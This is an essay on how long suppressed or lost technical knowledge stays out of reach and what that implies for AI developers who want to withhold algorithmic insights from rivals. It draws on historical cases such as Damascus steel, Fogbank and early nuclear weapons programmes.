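# How long suppressed technical knowledge stays suppressed, and what that means for containing AI capabilities

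## What it means for technical knowledge to be withheld, lost or recovered

If a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) finds a better way to train its models and keeps the method secret, how long will it be before somebody else has that method or another that works as well? Manufacturers have long asked this about their trade secrets, and governments about their weapons. Some people hope that AI developers can keep dangerous abilities from spreading by withholding the methods behind them. Withholding a method delays others, and the length of the delay depends on what sort of knowledge the developer holds and how many ways others have of getting it.

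### Kinds of technical knowledge

Explicit knowledge, such as a blueprint, a formula or computer code, is knowledge that people can write down, store and pass on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people learn by practice or from other practitioners, and that documents do not convey. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) (Ray, 2009, *Rethinking Polanyi's concept of tacit knowledge*). In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi observed that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and that a medical student who knows the textbook symptoms still has to learn diagnosis at the bedside.

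Scholars disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be written down. The management theorist Ikujiro Nonaka held that firms can convert it into words and numbers that anyone can understand. Ray thinks this reverses Polanyi's view that even a written formula means nothing to a reader who lacks the unwritten skill of applying it. If Nonaka is right, a company can write down all its know-how, and a thief who takes the documents gets all of it, but if Ray is right, the thief still lacks the skills that only the staff have.

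Much of the knowledge that engineers call tacit is probably just unwritten. In *Learning to build the bomb*, Carrigan (2007) describes Iranian engineers whose centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, kept destroying themselves although the engineers had the materials and plenty of documentation. The cause was a small habit of the technicians who assembled the parts. The engineers found it by trial and error, and lost a number of machines and probably some weeks of work in the process. Anyone who knew the answer could have written it in a line or passed it on in a phone call, but Polanyi's cyclist could not pass on the skill of riding that way.

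Knowledge of feasibility is knowing that something can be done, but not how. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" toward it. The figure isn't a measurement, but the effect is plausible, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, explains how it applies to governments. During the Second World War no state knew how much an atomic bomb would cost, even to the nearest factor of ten, or whether it would take years or decades. A state that spent too little would lose the money and have no weapon. Ord compares this to an all-pay auction, in which the losing bidders pay too. Proof that a bomb was possible removed the fear of paying for nothing, and the Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately after Hiroshima. The historian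 Steven Shapin likewise describes the bombing as the moment when the biggest secret of the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, came out.

### Lost, withheld and unwritten

How long knowledge stays out of reach depends largely on why it is out of reach. Lost knowledge has no living holder, so nobody can leak it or sell it. Its practitioners died or moved on, and their records are missing or nobody understands them any more. It comes back when somebody works it out again, perhaps with the help of surviving objects, and it may stay lost for good if nobody cares enough to try.

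Some people still have withheld knowledge, and that makes it hard to keep secret. They talk, change jobs and keep files, and a rival who can see their results has a strong reason to find out how they got them. Wiener wrote that human integrity never protects a secret as well as the original difficulty of discovering it did.

Knowledge that nobody has written down can't be stolen as a document, but it can be lost when the people who hold it retire. In practice, a single method usually exists in several forms at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads. An outsider could copy the code, steal the documents or get a developer to talk.

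### The routes by which knowledge comes back

Others can recover a piece of knowledge by rediscovering it, by hiring or training with people who have it, by stealing it, by studying the finished product, or by reading about it once somebody publishes. Evidence on how these compare is older than one would like. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers across 130 lines of business how well seven ways of learning about a competitor's new technology worked, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The average ratings were these:

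| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications or technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent disclosures | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

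The managers rated doing the research oneself highest, but the ratings were close together, so a firm that blocked any one of these channels would have left its rivals several others that were nearly as effective. The managers were rating effectiveness, not speed, and the list left out theft. The economist Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms and found that the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. That is an average for ordinary industrial secrets, and probably few of those firms guarded theirs as closely as a weapons laboratory would.

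Independent rediscovery can be very fast once related discoveries have been made. Ord's history describes how two physicists, Leo Szilard and Lev Landau, each thought of a nuclear chain reaction between 1933 and the end of 1938. After news broke in January 1939 that uranium atoms can split, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction, all within about a week. Szilard had meant to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts that Manhattan Project veterans later argued there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet scientists were just as able to discover the same physics.

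Rediscovery also delays the side that keeps the secret. Wiener describes a type of equation that came up in three separate American military projects during the war. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, three groups had to make essentially the same discovery. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

The movement of people matters most where the knowledge is tacit or unwritten. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers who lack some piece of know-how often can't find it in print, so they either develop it themselves or ask other specialists, and the specialists most likely to have it work for competitors. States have long taken seriously the risk that knowledge will leave with people. Wiener notes that Renaissance Venice ordered the assassination of emigrant artisans to protect its monopoly in certain crafts.

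Governments have sometimes focused on the wrong route by which knowledge spreads. After the Cold War the United States paid for programmes to stop former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills abroad. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Five of South Africa's laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

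Theft works best on explicit knowledge, and can work very well there. Soviet spies took thousands of pages from the American and British bomb programmes, and Ord estimates that key ideas leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. He concedes that only the Soviet Union had this sort of success and that unusual conditions, such as a supply of sympathetic recruits, may have helped.

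Anyone who can buy a product can take it apart, but doing so may not reveal the methods used to make it. This is presumably why the managers in the survey rated reverse engineering well above average for products and much lower for processes. In AI, a variant of reverse engineering is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets an outsider copy some of what a model does without seeing how its makers trained it.

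Publishing technical knowledge spreads it only to readers who notice it. American physicists published their creation of neptunium, a new element whose discovery led to plutonium. Ord writes that Soviet scientists came across the article three years later, after their spies had drawn attention to plutonium.

### What an AI developer has to keep

An AI model is made from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train or run the model. Data is the text, images or other material it learns from. Algorithms are the methods for using compute to learn from data, including the model's design and the procedure that adjusts it during training. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

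If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the computation, it doubles the developer's effective compute, which is the actual computing power multiplied by the gain from better methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain a year.

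The same RAND report calls the sources of such gains algorithmic insights. The term covers new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar desirable features. Some apply before or during training, such as the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models) or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. Still others make finished models cheaper to run or get better answers out of them. The definition covers practical implementation as well as ideas, so it includes training know-how. It excludes weights, raw data and methods that are already public.

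Insights vary enormously in how easily they escape, and RAND describes the variation with six properties, including size, access, medium and observability. *Size* is how much information the insight contains. A tuning trick may fit into a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. *Access* is how many staff need the insight to do their jobs. *Medium* is where the insight is stored, whether in documents, code, model weights or only someone's memory. *Observability* is whether outsiders can infer the insight from how the system behaves. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but competitors easily noticed and reproduced the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

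The other two properties concern what an insight is worth to whoever obtains it. *Transferability* is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. *Shelf life* is how long it keeps its value, which it can lose when someone else finds the same insight or when the field moves on and nobody needs it any more. According to RAND, some insights give an advantage for weeks and others possibly for years. Wiener had obsolescence in mind when he wrote that information stored in a changing world loses most of its value.

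RAND found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Experts at its workshop thought that an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could be brief enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight provides no model but may improve every model the thief builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly. That adversary could have made any language model it trained far more usable. An insight is of little use to someone without the compute, data and engineers to apply it, except perhaps to sell.

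### Adding up the routes

When several routes to a secret are open at once, it lasts only as long as the fastest route takes, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a simple estimate of this wait as one component of a model in which withholding delays some groups more than others. The wait ends when a given actor can first use an adequate substitute, meaning any way of getting the same capability that is good enough for that actor's purpose. What counts as adequate therefore depends on the task. A rival AI model might be good enough at finding software flaws but useless for carrying out a whole intrusion.

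Give each route *i* a constant rate r_i, the chance per year that it delivers. A route with a rate of one half a year takes two years on average. The probability that the route has not delivered by time t is e^(−r_i t). The secret survives to time t only if every route has failed so far, and if the routes are independent that probability is the product of the separate ones, e^(−(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)t). This is the curve for a single route whose rate is the sum of all the rates. So:

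expected wait = 1 / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)

Suppose, for illustration, that a secret would take four years on average to get out through rediscovery alone, two through the movement of staff and three through theft. The rates are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3 a year, which add up to 13/12, so the expected wait is 12/13 of a year, or about 11 months. That is less than half the two-year wait for staff movement, the fastest route, by itself. The chance that the secret lasts two full years is about 11 per cent.

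If the developer prevented all theft, the remaining rates would add up to 3/4 and the expected wait would rise by five months, to 16 months. No company has security that good. Stopping the movement of staff instead would raise the expected wait to about 21 months. Doing both would raise it to only four years, because others could still rediscover the knowledge.

The formula assumes that the rates are constant and the routes independent, and there is reason to doubt both. If the rate is constant, a secret that has survived three years is just as likely to get out in the next year as it was in its first. This was not true of the nuclear chain reaction, which two people thought of in six years and three more in about a week, because a related discovery had changed the problem. When a field is advancing quickly, the formula will probably overestimate the chance of a secret getting out early on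 and underestimate it later.

The routes are probably not independent, because one event can speed up several of them. A product launch that proves a method feasible might prompt rivals to research, recruit and spy in the same month. Commey acknowledges that his version rules out such common shocks. Levin and colleagues found that the ratings for publications, conversations and hiring were strongly correlated, so where one of these channels worked well, the others tended to as well. In the extreme case, where the average waits are unchanged but all three routes speed up or slow down together, the expected wait in the invented example would be two years, the same as for staff movement alone, and closing off theft would not lengthen it. Effort can also shift between routes. A rival whose spies fail may spend the money on recruiters instead, which would make the 16-month estimate too long.

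The formula also doesn't cover how the requirements within a single route combine. If an actor needs two things and can pursue them at the same time, the total wait is the longer of the two waits. For example, a company that steals a training recipe in its third month but doesn't get enough chips until its twentieth can't use the recipe until month twenty. If the actor has to finish one before starting the other, the total wait is the sum of the two.

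## Technologies that were lost and later recovered

Lost technologies give some idea of how long rediscovery takes by itself, because nobody still has the knowledge and so it can't be obtained by hiring experts or stealing secrets. Recovery has taken anywhere from about a year to well over a thousand years, though in most of the longest cases hardly anyone was trying.

### Roman concrete and Greek fire

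The Romans made concrete from lime, volcanic ash and lumps of stone, and some of their walls and domes have stood for two thousand years. Builders in western Europe largely gave it up after the empire there collapsed in the fifth century. They still had instructions in surviving copies of a book by the architect Vitruvius, written in the first century BC. He told builders to burn limestone into quicklime and then "extinguish" it. Readers have usually taken this to mean soaking the lime in water before adding the ash.

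That reading may be wrong, or at least incomplete. In *Hot mixing*, Seymour, Maragh and colleagues (2023) examined mortar from the city wall of Privernum, near Rome. It contained many white lumps of lime, which earlier researchers had often blamed on careless mixing or badly burned limestone. The chemistry of the lumps suggested that they had formed in hot, dry conditions. This would happen if the builders put quicklime straight into the mix, because quicklime heats up sharply as it absorbs water.

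The lime lumps might also explain why the walls last. Water that enters a crack dissolves calcium from the lumps and deposits it again as calcite, which fills the crack. Ordinary concrete can seal cracks only up to about 0.2 millimetres wide. To test whether quicklime helps, the researchers split samples of modern concrete made with and without it, set the halves half a millimetre apart and ran water through the gap for 30 days. In the samples with quicklime, the flow fell almost to zero within one to three weeks, while the control kept leaking. The experiment shows that lime lumps can seal a crack, but the test mix used modern Portland cement, so it remains unclear how much they helped Roman concrete.

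Better evidence of the method came from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 buried a house during building work. Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology*, found a dry heap of volcanic ash with granules of quicklime already mixed in. The unfinished wall nearby had the same basic composition. Builders who soaked their lime first would not have needed such a heap.

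This evidence comes from one building site, however, and Live Science's *This has re-written our understanding of Roman concrete manufacture* cautions that it is hard to tell how widespread hot mixing was. Zhu, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Mineralized carbonates contribute to the millennial durability of Roman concrete*, studied a latrine at the emperor Hadrian's villa and found no direct evidence of deliberate hot mixing. They thought incomplete burning and partial soaking were a safer explanation of the lumps there. They credit much of the concrete's durability to calcite that grew over centuries as the lime absorbed carbon dioxide. If they are right, concrete made the Roman way today would need centuries to gain the same durability.

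No technical account of Greek fire survives like the one Vitruvius left of Roman concrete. Byzantine ships used this incendiary against enemy fleets from the late seventh century. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son never to give it to foreigners, whatever they offered. The historian Alex Roland, in *Secrecy, Technology, and War* (1992), argued that the Byzantines divided up the knowledge so that very few people understood the whole system of liquid, equipment and trained crews. This seems to have worked. In 812 the Bulgars captured 36 of the devices that projected the fire, along with a stock of the liquid, but no chronicle records that they ever used them.

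The Byzantines may have guarded Greek fire so closely that they lost it themselves. A secret that few people hold can disappear with a palace coup or a lost province. References to Greek fire thin out in the twelfth century, and there is no clear record of the defenders using it when crusaders took Constantinople in 1204. Historians still disagree about the recipe.

### Ingredients that nobody knew about

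Damascus swords were famous for the wavy pattern on their blades. Smiths forged them from small cakes of high-carbon Indian steel called wootz. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 1998) dates the last blades of the best quality to around 1750. According to *Damascus Steel Revisited* (Verhoeven, Pendray and colleagues, 2018), nobody could make Damascus blades of any quality after about 1850.

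Europeans were eager to copy these swords, but the French scientist Réaumur reported in 1722 that Parisian smiths could not even forge the Indian cakes. For the next two centuries, metallurgists published methods that they said worked. *Damascus Steel and Crucible Steel in Central Asia* (2000) credits one of them, the Russian Pavel Anosov, with a successful replication in the nineteenth century. Verhoeven and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring a true copy to match the old blades in composition, surface pattern and internal structure. By their account, modern bladesmiths could not make such a copy with any of the earlier methods, including Anosov's. The art was therefore lost for about 90 years if Anosov's replication counts, or about 240 if it does not.

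Verhoeven, a metallurgist, and Pendray, a bladesmith, met their own test in the 1990s. The missing factor was a trace impurity in the steel, mainly vanadium. As little as 40 parts per million makes the hard particles in the steel line up in bands during forging, and these bands produce the pattern. They discovered this partly by luck, because one of their raw materials came from a Canadian ore that contains vanadium. When they then analysed seven old blades, six had at least 40 parts per million of vanadium, and the seventh had enough manganese to produce the same effect.

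From this they developed a theory of how the art died. A master could teach an apprentice how to heat the steel and grind the blade, but not how to pick the right ingot, because ingots with and without vanadium look exactly alike. If the mine ran out, the technique would have stopped working, and masters would have had no reason to keep teaching it. If good ore turned up again two generations later, nobody would have known what to do with it. This is a guess, and the researchers say that checking it would take data on the Indian ores. But it does explain why the smiths themselves lost the art, which secrecy alone doesn't.

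The British navy lost a cure for scurvy in much the same way. The disease killed sailors on long voyages until 1795, when the navy adopted lemon juice as a preventive and scurvy almost vanished from the fleet. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. People used the names "lemon" and "lime" loosely and tended to think that the acid prevented scurvy, and limes are at least as acidic. But the lime juice was only about a quarter as effective against scurvy, and processing and storage weakened it further.

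For years nobody noticed that the navy's switch from lemon to lime juice had weakened its protection against scurvy, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews got fresh food more often. Then scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in the spring of 1876, although its crews had drunk lime juice through the winter. Many doctors decided that juice had never been the real cure and blamed tainted meat. Kenneth Carpenter's *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986) describes how the cure was recovered. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers found that guinea pigs, unlike most laboratory animals, get scurvy, which let scientists test foods quickly. A group in London showed in 1918 that limes were much weaker than lemons, and in 1932 chemists identified vitamin C as the substance that prevents scurvy. The navy had missed the effect of the switch because it had handed out the cure for decades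 without knowing what was in it.

### Fogbank

Even a well-funded government laboratory with modern instruments can make the same mistake. The United States uses a classified material called Fogbank in some of its nuclear warheads. It made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the production plant in the 1990s and dismantled nearly all of the plant. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, describes what happened when the country needed more Fogbank.

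In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, was starting to refurbish the W76. It had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The agency saw the danger and planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in a small pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make.

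The agency then carried out very little of this. Funding for the pilot plant ran out in 2003, and although some was restored the next year, the engineers did less work there than they had planned. The new plant opened about a year late. The agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An internal review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

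In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in its final batches. An emergency effort, "Code Blue", failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The problems cost $69 million, of which $22 million went to fixing production, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on standby.

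Los Alamos National Laboratory's short public article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009) explains why the remade Fogbank performed poorly. The old process had left an impurity in the material that turned out to be essential. The original makers had not known this, and modern cleaning removed the impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also summarizes the article as identifying the impurity as the cause. MSDN Magazine (2016), a magazine for programmers, tells the story as a warning about old software and says that engineers struggled for months to see why their version performed poorly.

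In a statement that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA insisted that it had never lost the recipe for the material, only many of the experienced staff. GAO wrote that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make it. Both accounts could be true if the original makers didn't know that the impurity mattered. Even a complete set of their instructions would then not have mentioned it, and the agency could have had the recipe and still been unable to make the material.

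The share of the delay caused by lost knowledge is harder to determine. GAO points out that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the programme's delay, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning did at least as much harm as the shortage of trained people. The agency says it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008, roughly a year after it found the bad batches. That year is probably the best estimate of how long the missing knowledge delayed a well-funded organisation once it was trying in earnest. The agency spent much of the time before that building a plant and reallocating money.

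### An engine whose drawings survived

Five F-1 engines lifted each Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon and last flew in 1973. Lee Hutchinson reported in Ars Technica in 2013 that NASA still had the engine's design documents, despite a popular story that it had thrown them away, but that they weren't enough to build the engine again. Workers had built the engines largely by hand, and welders and machinists made many small adjustments to get each one to work, often without recording them in the official drawings.

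In 2012 NASA was considering whether an updated F-1 could power the boosters of a new heavy rocket. A team of young engineers at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took apart an engine from storage. They scanned the parts with structured light, which measures a surface from the way a projected pattern bends across it, to make computer models of the engine as the workers had actually built it. They also restored the gas generator, the burner that drives the engine's fuel pumps, and test-fired it in January 2013.

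This work took a small team about a year and gave NASA an understanding of the engine and one working component. Nobody has fired a complete new F-1. Contractors proposed a modern version with far fewer parts, which would have been easier to make than a faithful copy, but NASA chose other boosters. The recovery also depended on leftover engines, because the engineers could not have seen what the welders did from the drawings alone.

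### Skill loss in small populations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued that a society can lose skills simply because too few people practise them. He set out a mathematical model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In the model a population has N learners in each generation, and each learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. Most copies come out worse than the original. A few, through luck or a useful mistake, come out better. The average skill of the population, z̄, then changes from one generation to the next by

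Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. β measures how widely the copies vary. Wide variation helps because the next generation copies only the best result. The constant ε is about 0.577 and comes from the lopsided bell curve Henrich assumed for the copies. The last term, ln N, is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. It is included because the best of many attempts is likely to beat the best of a few, although each extra learner adds less than the one before.

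Skill grows when the right-hand side is positive and decays when it is negative. The two balance at a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − ε)

In an example with invented numbers, a skill needs about 620 learners to survive if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if α is nine times β. This modest increase in difficulty multiplies the required population by more than seven, so a shrinking population should lose its hardest skills first and keep the easy ones.

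Henrich built the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, it had perhaps 4,000 people, who had a much smaller range of tools than Aboriginal Australians on the mainland. Bone tools disappear from the island's archaeological record by about 3,500 years ago, and people seem to have stopped eating fish around the same time. Henrich argues that after the separation the island had too few learners to keep up the more difficult crafts.

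Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the idea with 366 players of a computer game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then learn only from one another. In larger groups, the designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and both were more likely to survive. Group size can therefore affect whether people retain a technology, but players who learn a game in one sitting have little in common with a society that teaches its children over many years.

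Henrich's critics mostly dispute whether any of this happened in Tasmania. Dwight Read (2006) compared hunter-gatherer societies and found that the complexity of their tools correlates with the demands of the environment, not with population size. On this view, the Tasmanians had adequate tools for the way they lived and may have given some up because they no longer needed them. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) objected that people in many traditional societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best practitioner, which removes much of the advantage of a large population. They also found that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence does not support population size as a general explanation. Henrich and several co-authors replied that the effect survives under other assumptions about whom people copy. They may be right about the mathematics, but this doesn't show that Tasmanians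 lost tools they still wanted.

Henrich's model is probably more useful for understanding workshops than islands. When a weapons plant closes, N, the number of people learning its craft, falls to almost nothing in one generation, and some scholars claim that even nuclear weapons could be uninvented this way. But the learners in Henrich's model have no documents, recordings or surviving machines, all of which reduce α, the difficulty of copying a skill. The model also doesn't cover cases like vanadium in Damascus steel or vitamin C in scurvy cures, because people can't pass on through practice what even the best practitioner doesn't know.

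### Why the long waits mislead

Stories of lost technology are a badly biased sample. A technique that nobody tried to revive probably has no story, and thousands of crafts may have disappeared unrecorded, so permanent loss looks rarer than it is. Easy recoveries also leave few stories, which makes recovery look harder than it is. A magazine is unlikely to write about an engineer who gets an old machine running after two weeks with the manual. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

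The number of years a technology stayed lost also overstates the effort needed to recover it. Medieval builders went without Roman concrete for centuries, but no rival kingdom was doing research to recover it. Damascus steel is the strongest case for a long delay, because skilled Europeans tried to reproduce it, on and off, from the early eighteenth century. But they could not have traced its pattern to 40 parts per million of vanadium without chemical methods that did not yet exist, just as doctors could not easily compare lemons with limes as treatments for scurvy until they had an animal that gets the disease. The length of such delays therefore depends partly on how fast related science advances.

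Most people who wanted what the old technique did for them also found another way to get it:

| What went missing | When | What people used instead | When the original came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman concrete | from the 5th century | Portland cement, patented in 1824 | 2023–2025, with the method still in dispute |
| Greek fire | 12th or 13th century | gunpowder weapons, from the 14th century | never |
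| Damascus steel | about 1750–1850 | cheap industrial steel, from the 1850s | 1990s, by the strict test |
| The cure for scurvy | 1860s | fresh food on shorter voyages, in the same decades | 1918–1932 |
| The F-1 engine | after 1973 | the Space Shuttle's engines and boosters, from 1981 | never as a complete new engine |
| Fogbank | 1990s | a substitute material, due for approval by the end of 2009 | spring 2008 |

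The substitutes were not always as good. Scientific American describes modern cement as strong but short-lived, and it often cracks within decades. But most modern concrete contains steel bars, which Roman concrete did not, and one specialist told Scientific American that steel is "the elephant in the room" for anyone who hopes to build the Roman way. Builders wanted a material that set reliably and carried a load, and they could make one without knowing what Vitruvius meant.

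Fogbank is the only case in the table where the original clearly came back before the substitute was ready. This happened because the customer, the Navy, strongly preferred the old material. It had a record in nuclear tests, and computer simulations in 2000 could not prove that a replacement would behave identically. A buyer who insists on exactly the same thing has to recover the original. Most rivals of an AI developer would settle for an adequate substitute, so withholding a method would probably delay them for much less time than they would need to work out what the developer did.

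## What nuclear weapons designers say about unwritten knowledge

Fogbank was one material in one warhead. In a 1995 study, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, considered whether the whole craft of designing nuclear weapons could disappear in a similar way. MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the study almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. They argued that designers depend on tacit knowledge as well as on textbooks, and that tacit knowledge dies out when people stop using it. If nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, they argued, anyone who wanted one afterwards would have to go through something like the original invention again. Most people assume that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the physics is in textbooks, a belief the two called "largely wrong" in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the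 atomic bomb?*

Between 1989 and 1991, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Some were designers, and others were experts in the computer programs that designers use. The sociologists had no security clearance, so they asked about how designers work and not about the features of particular weapons. For the history, they drew on published accounts by other scholars, such as David Holloway on the Soviet programme and Margaret Gowing on the British one. They call their reading of the historical record tentative because those scholars had not been looking for tacit knowledge.

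### How designers learn judgment

The physicists who founded Los Alamos in 1943 already had the basic idea of the bomb, and some expected the rest to be easy. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought it would be obvious how to put a bomb together once there was enough nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, which might have been done at another site, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had thought trivial.

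Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that much of what they knew was still unwritten, even though by the 1980s they had computer programs of up to a million lines. One designer estimated that the programs accounted for at most 95 per cent of what happens in an explosion, and sometimes for only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Because the programs were limited, the designers also relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which parts of a calculation to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter.

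A new physicist needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Beginners took their results to senior colleagues who had seen many tests, and proposed designs that those colleagues mostly rejected. One Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that about one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test. The United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s by one interviewee's count, and about seventy by another's. One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

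Manufacturing also depended on the designers' judgment. Parts got nicked and scratched in the factory, and throwing away every damaged one would have cost too much. No specification could have listed every possible scratch, so for each type of weapon, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether an imperfect part was good enough.

The interviewees had a motive to stress the importance of tacit knowledge, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and could argue that designers' judgment depends on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists did not claim their programs were enough, although they had some reason to. This is a fair reply, but all these people worked in the same few laboratories and may have shared the same professional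 beliefs.

A more serious limitation is that most of these designers had only worked on highly refined weapons, which were built close to the point where they would fail. Everyone involved agreed that designing such weapons takes experienced judgment, but it is less clear how much a cruder weapon would take.

### Copying with the plans in hand

The spread of nuclear weapons provides evidence that doesn't depend on designers' opinions of themselves. If explicit knowledge were enough, a team with good documents should have finished much faster than the Manhattan Project. The durations below follow from the dates MacKenzie and Spinardi give.

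| Programme | Help from earlier bomb designers | Years to first successful test |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | none | 3 |
| Soviet Union | a diagram and description from a spy | 4 |
| Britain | staff who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 |
| France | none known | 5 |
| China | a few papers that Soviet advisers left behind | about 9 |
| Livermore | access to Los Alamos's files | 2½ |

The Soviet team decided copying the American bomb would be safer than continuing with its own design. It had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. He later said his colleagues had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans. As a Soviet scientist, he had reasons to play down what the spies contributed, but the team did struggle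 with engineering and had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy.

Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos as members of its wartime mission. Some of them helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could avoid repeating the American work, but it still had to repeat much of that work. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, was for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The mission's members knew what the finished bomb should be like, but none of them had seen how every part was made. The British also meant to build an exact copy but changed the design twice.

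Livermore opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Although its cleared staff could read whatever Los Alamos had written, its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first left the tower that held the device standing. The tests failed partly because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a proven weapon, so the failures are only partly evidence of missing skill.

Pakistan may be the clearest case of a country with a complete set of plans. American officials said China had given it a bomb design that had already worked in a test, but Pakistan reportedly took several years to master it. One official remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can make a cake on the first try. This evidence comes mostly from unnamed officials and press reports, so it is weaker than the Soviet and British records.

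Every country's first nuclear test seems to have worked, which the sociologists acknowledge counts against their argument. If designers could learn judgment only from nuclear tests, some of those first tests should have failed. The new programmes probably made up for their inexperience with large staffs and long series of smaller experiments, so missing know-how slowed them down and raised their expenses but didn't make their first tests fail.

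### What would make rebuilding easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that people rebuilding the bomb after a long gap would have advantages that Los Alamos lacked. They would already know that a bomb could be built. Britain's first test, for example, helped persuade the French government that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build one. Later builders also knew which wartime approaches had worked, so the Soviet Union could put most of its early effort into one, while the Americans had pursued several in case some failed.

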